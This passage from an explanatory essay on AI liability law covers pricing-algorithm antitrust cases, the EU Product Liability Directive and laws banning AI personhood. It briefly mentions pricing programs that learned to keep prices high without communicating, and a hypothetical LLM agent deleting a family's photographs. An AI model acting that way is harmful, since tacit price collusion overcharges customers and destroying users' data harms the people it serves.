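Competition law is less flexible, because the main American ban on price-fixing requires an agreement. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested judging pricing algorithms by replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If it is illegal for rival firms to give Bob their confidential prices and let him tell them what to charge, it is also illegal for them to use software to do the same.

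The Justice Department's case against RealPage follows this pattern. In its 2024 complaint, the department alleged that landlords shared private data about their rents with the company, whose software used the data to recommend rents to competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software would stop using rivals' private data to recommend rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. In its 2026 remarks on pricing software, the department also rejected the excuse that "the model did it".

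That is a sound answer to a firm that has joined an agreement and blames the software for carrying it out. It doesn't help much where there was no agreement, as in the experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs no longer alleged that the hotels pooled confidential information through it. Customers may pay too much whether or not there was an agreement, but the law requires a meeting of minds, and two programs that adapt to each other may not provide one.

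### Products that keep learning

The European Union has gone further than American courts in treating software as a product. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 and covers software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

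Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was as safe as people are entitled to expect must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The law thus accepts Matthias's premise that makers cannot predict everything a learning machine will do, but not his conclusion that it would be wrong to hold them liable.

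It also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption. Foreseeability still matters to some extent, because a manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may limit this defence. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own failure to investigate.

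The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If an LLM agent deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim. Neither the kettle shop's customers nor Moffatt would have one, because overpaying is a purely financial loss. Discrimination doesn't count by itself, so the directive would not help someone in Mobley's position. A feed ranker that made its readers angrier at their political opponents would also not be covered, unless the anger amounted to a medical condition.

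A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, was meant to help with claims based on fault, including some that product liability does not cover. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused what the AI did or failed to do. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Such claims now depend on each country's rules of fault and proof.

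### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out treating an AI system itself as the defendant. Idaho declared in 2022 that AI may not be granted personhood, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its courts and other public bodies from recognising AI as a person. Idaho and Utah passed their laws partly in response to campaigns for legal rights for rivers and lakes, and both laws list AI alongside animals and parts of the natural environment.

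Laws that ban legal personhood for AI are an obstacle to proposals to give AI agents a limited form of it so that victims have something to sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that personhood could let those who profited from creating an AI avoid liability for the harm it does. But where no owner can be found, a ban may leave the victim with nobody to sue.

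The bans on AI personhood also don't settle whether AI systems act. Idaho's law denies personhood to animals too, yet a dog that opens a gate and chases a cyclist has plainly done something, even though no one can sue the dog.
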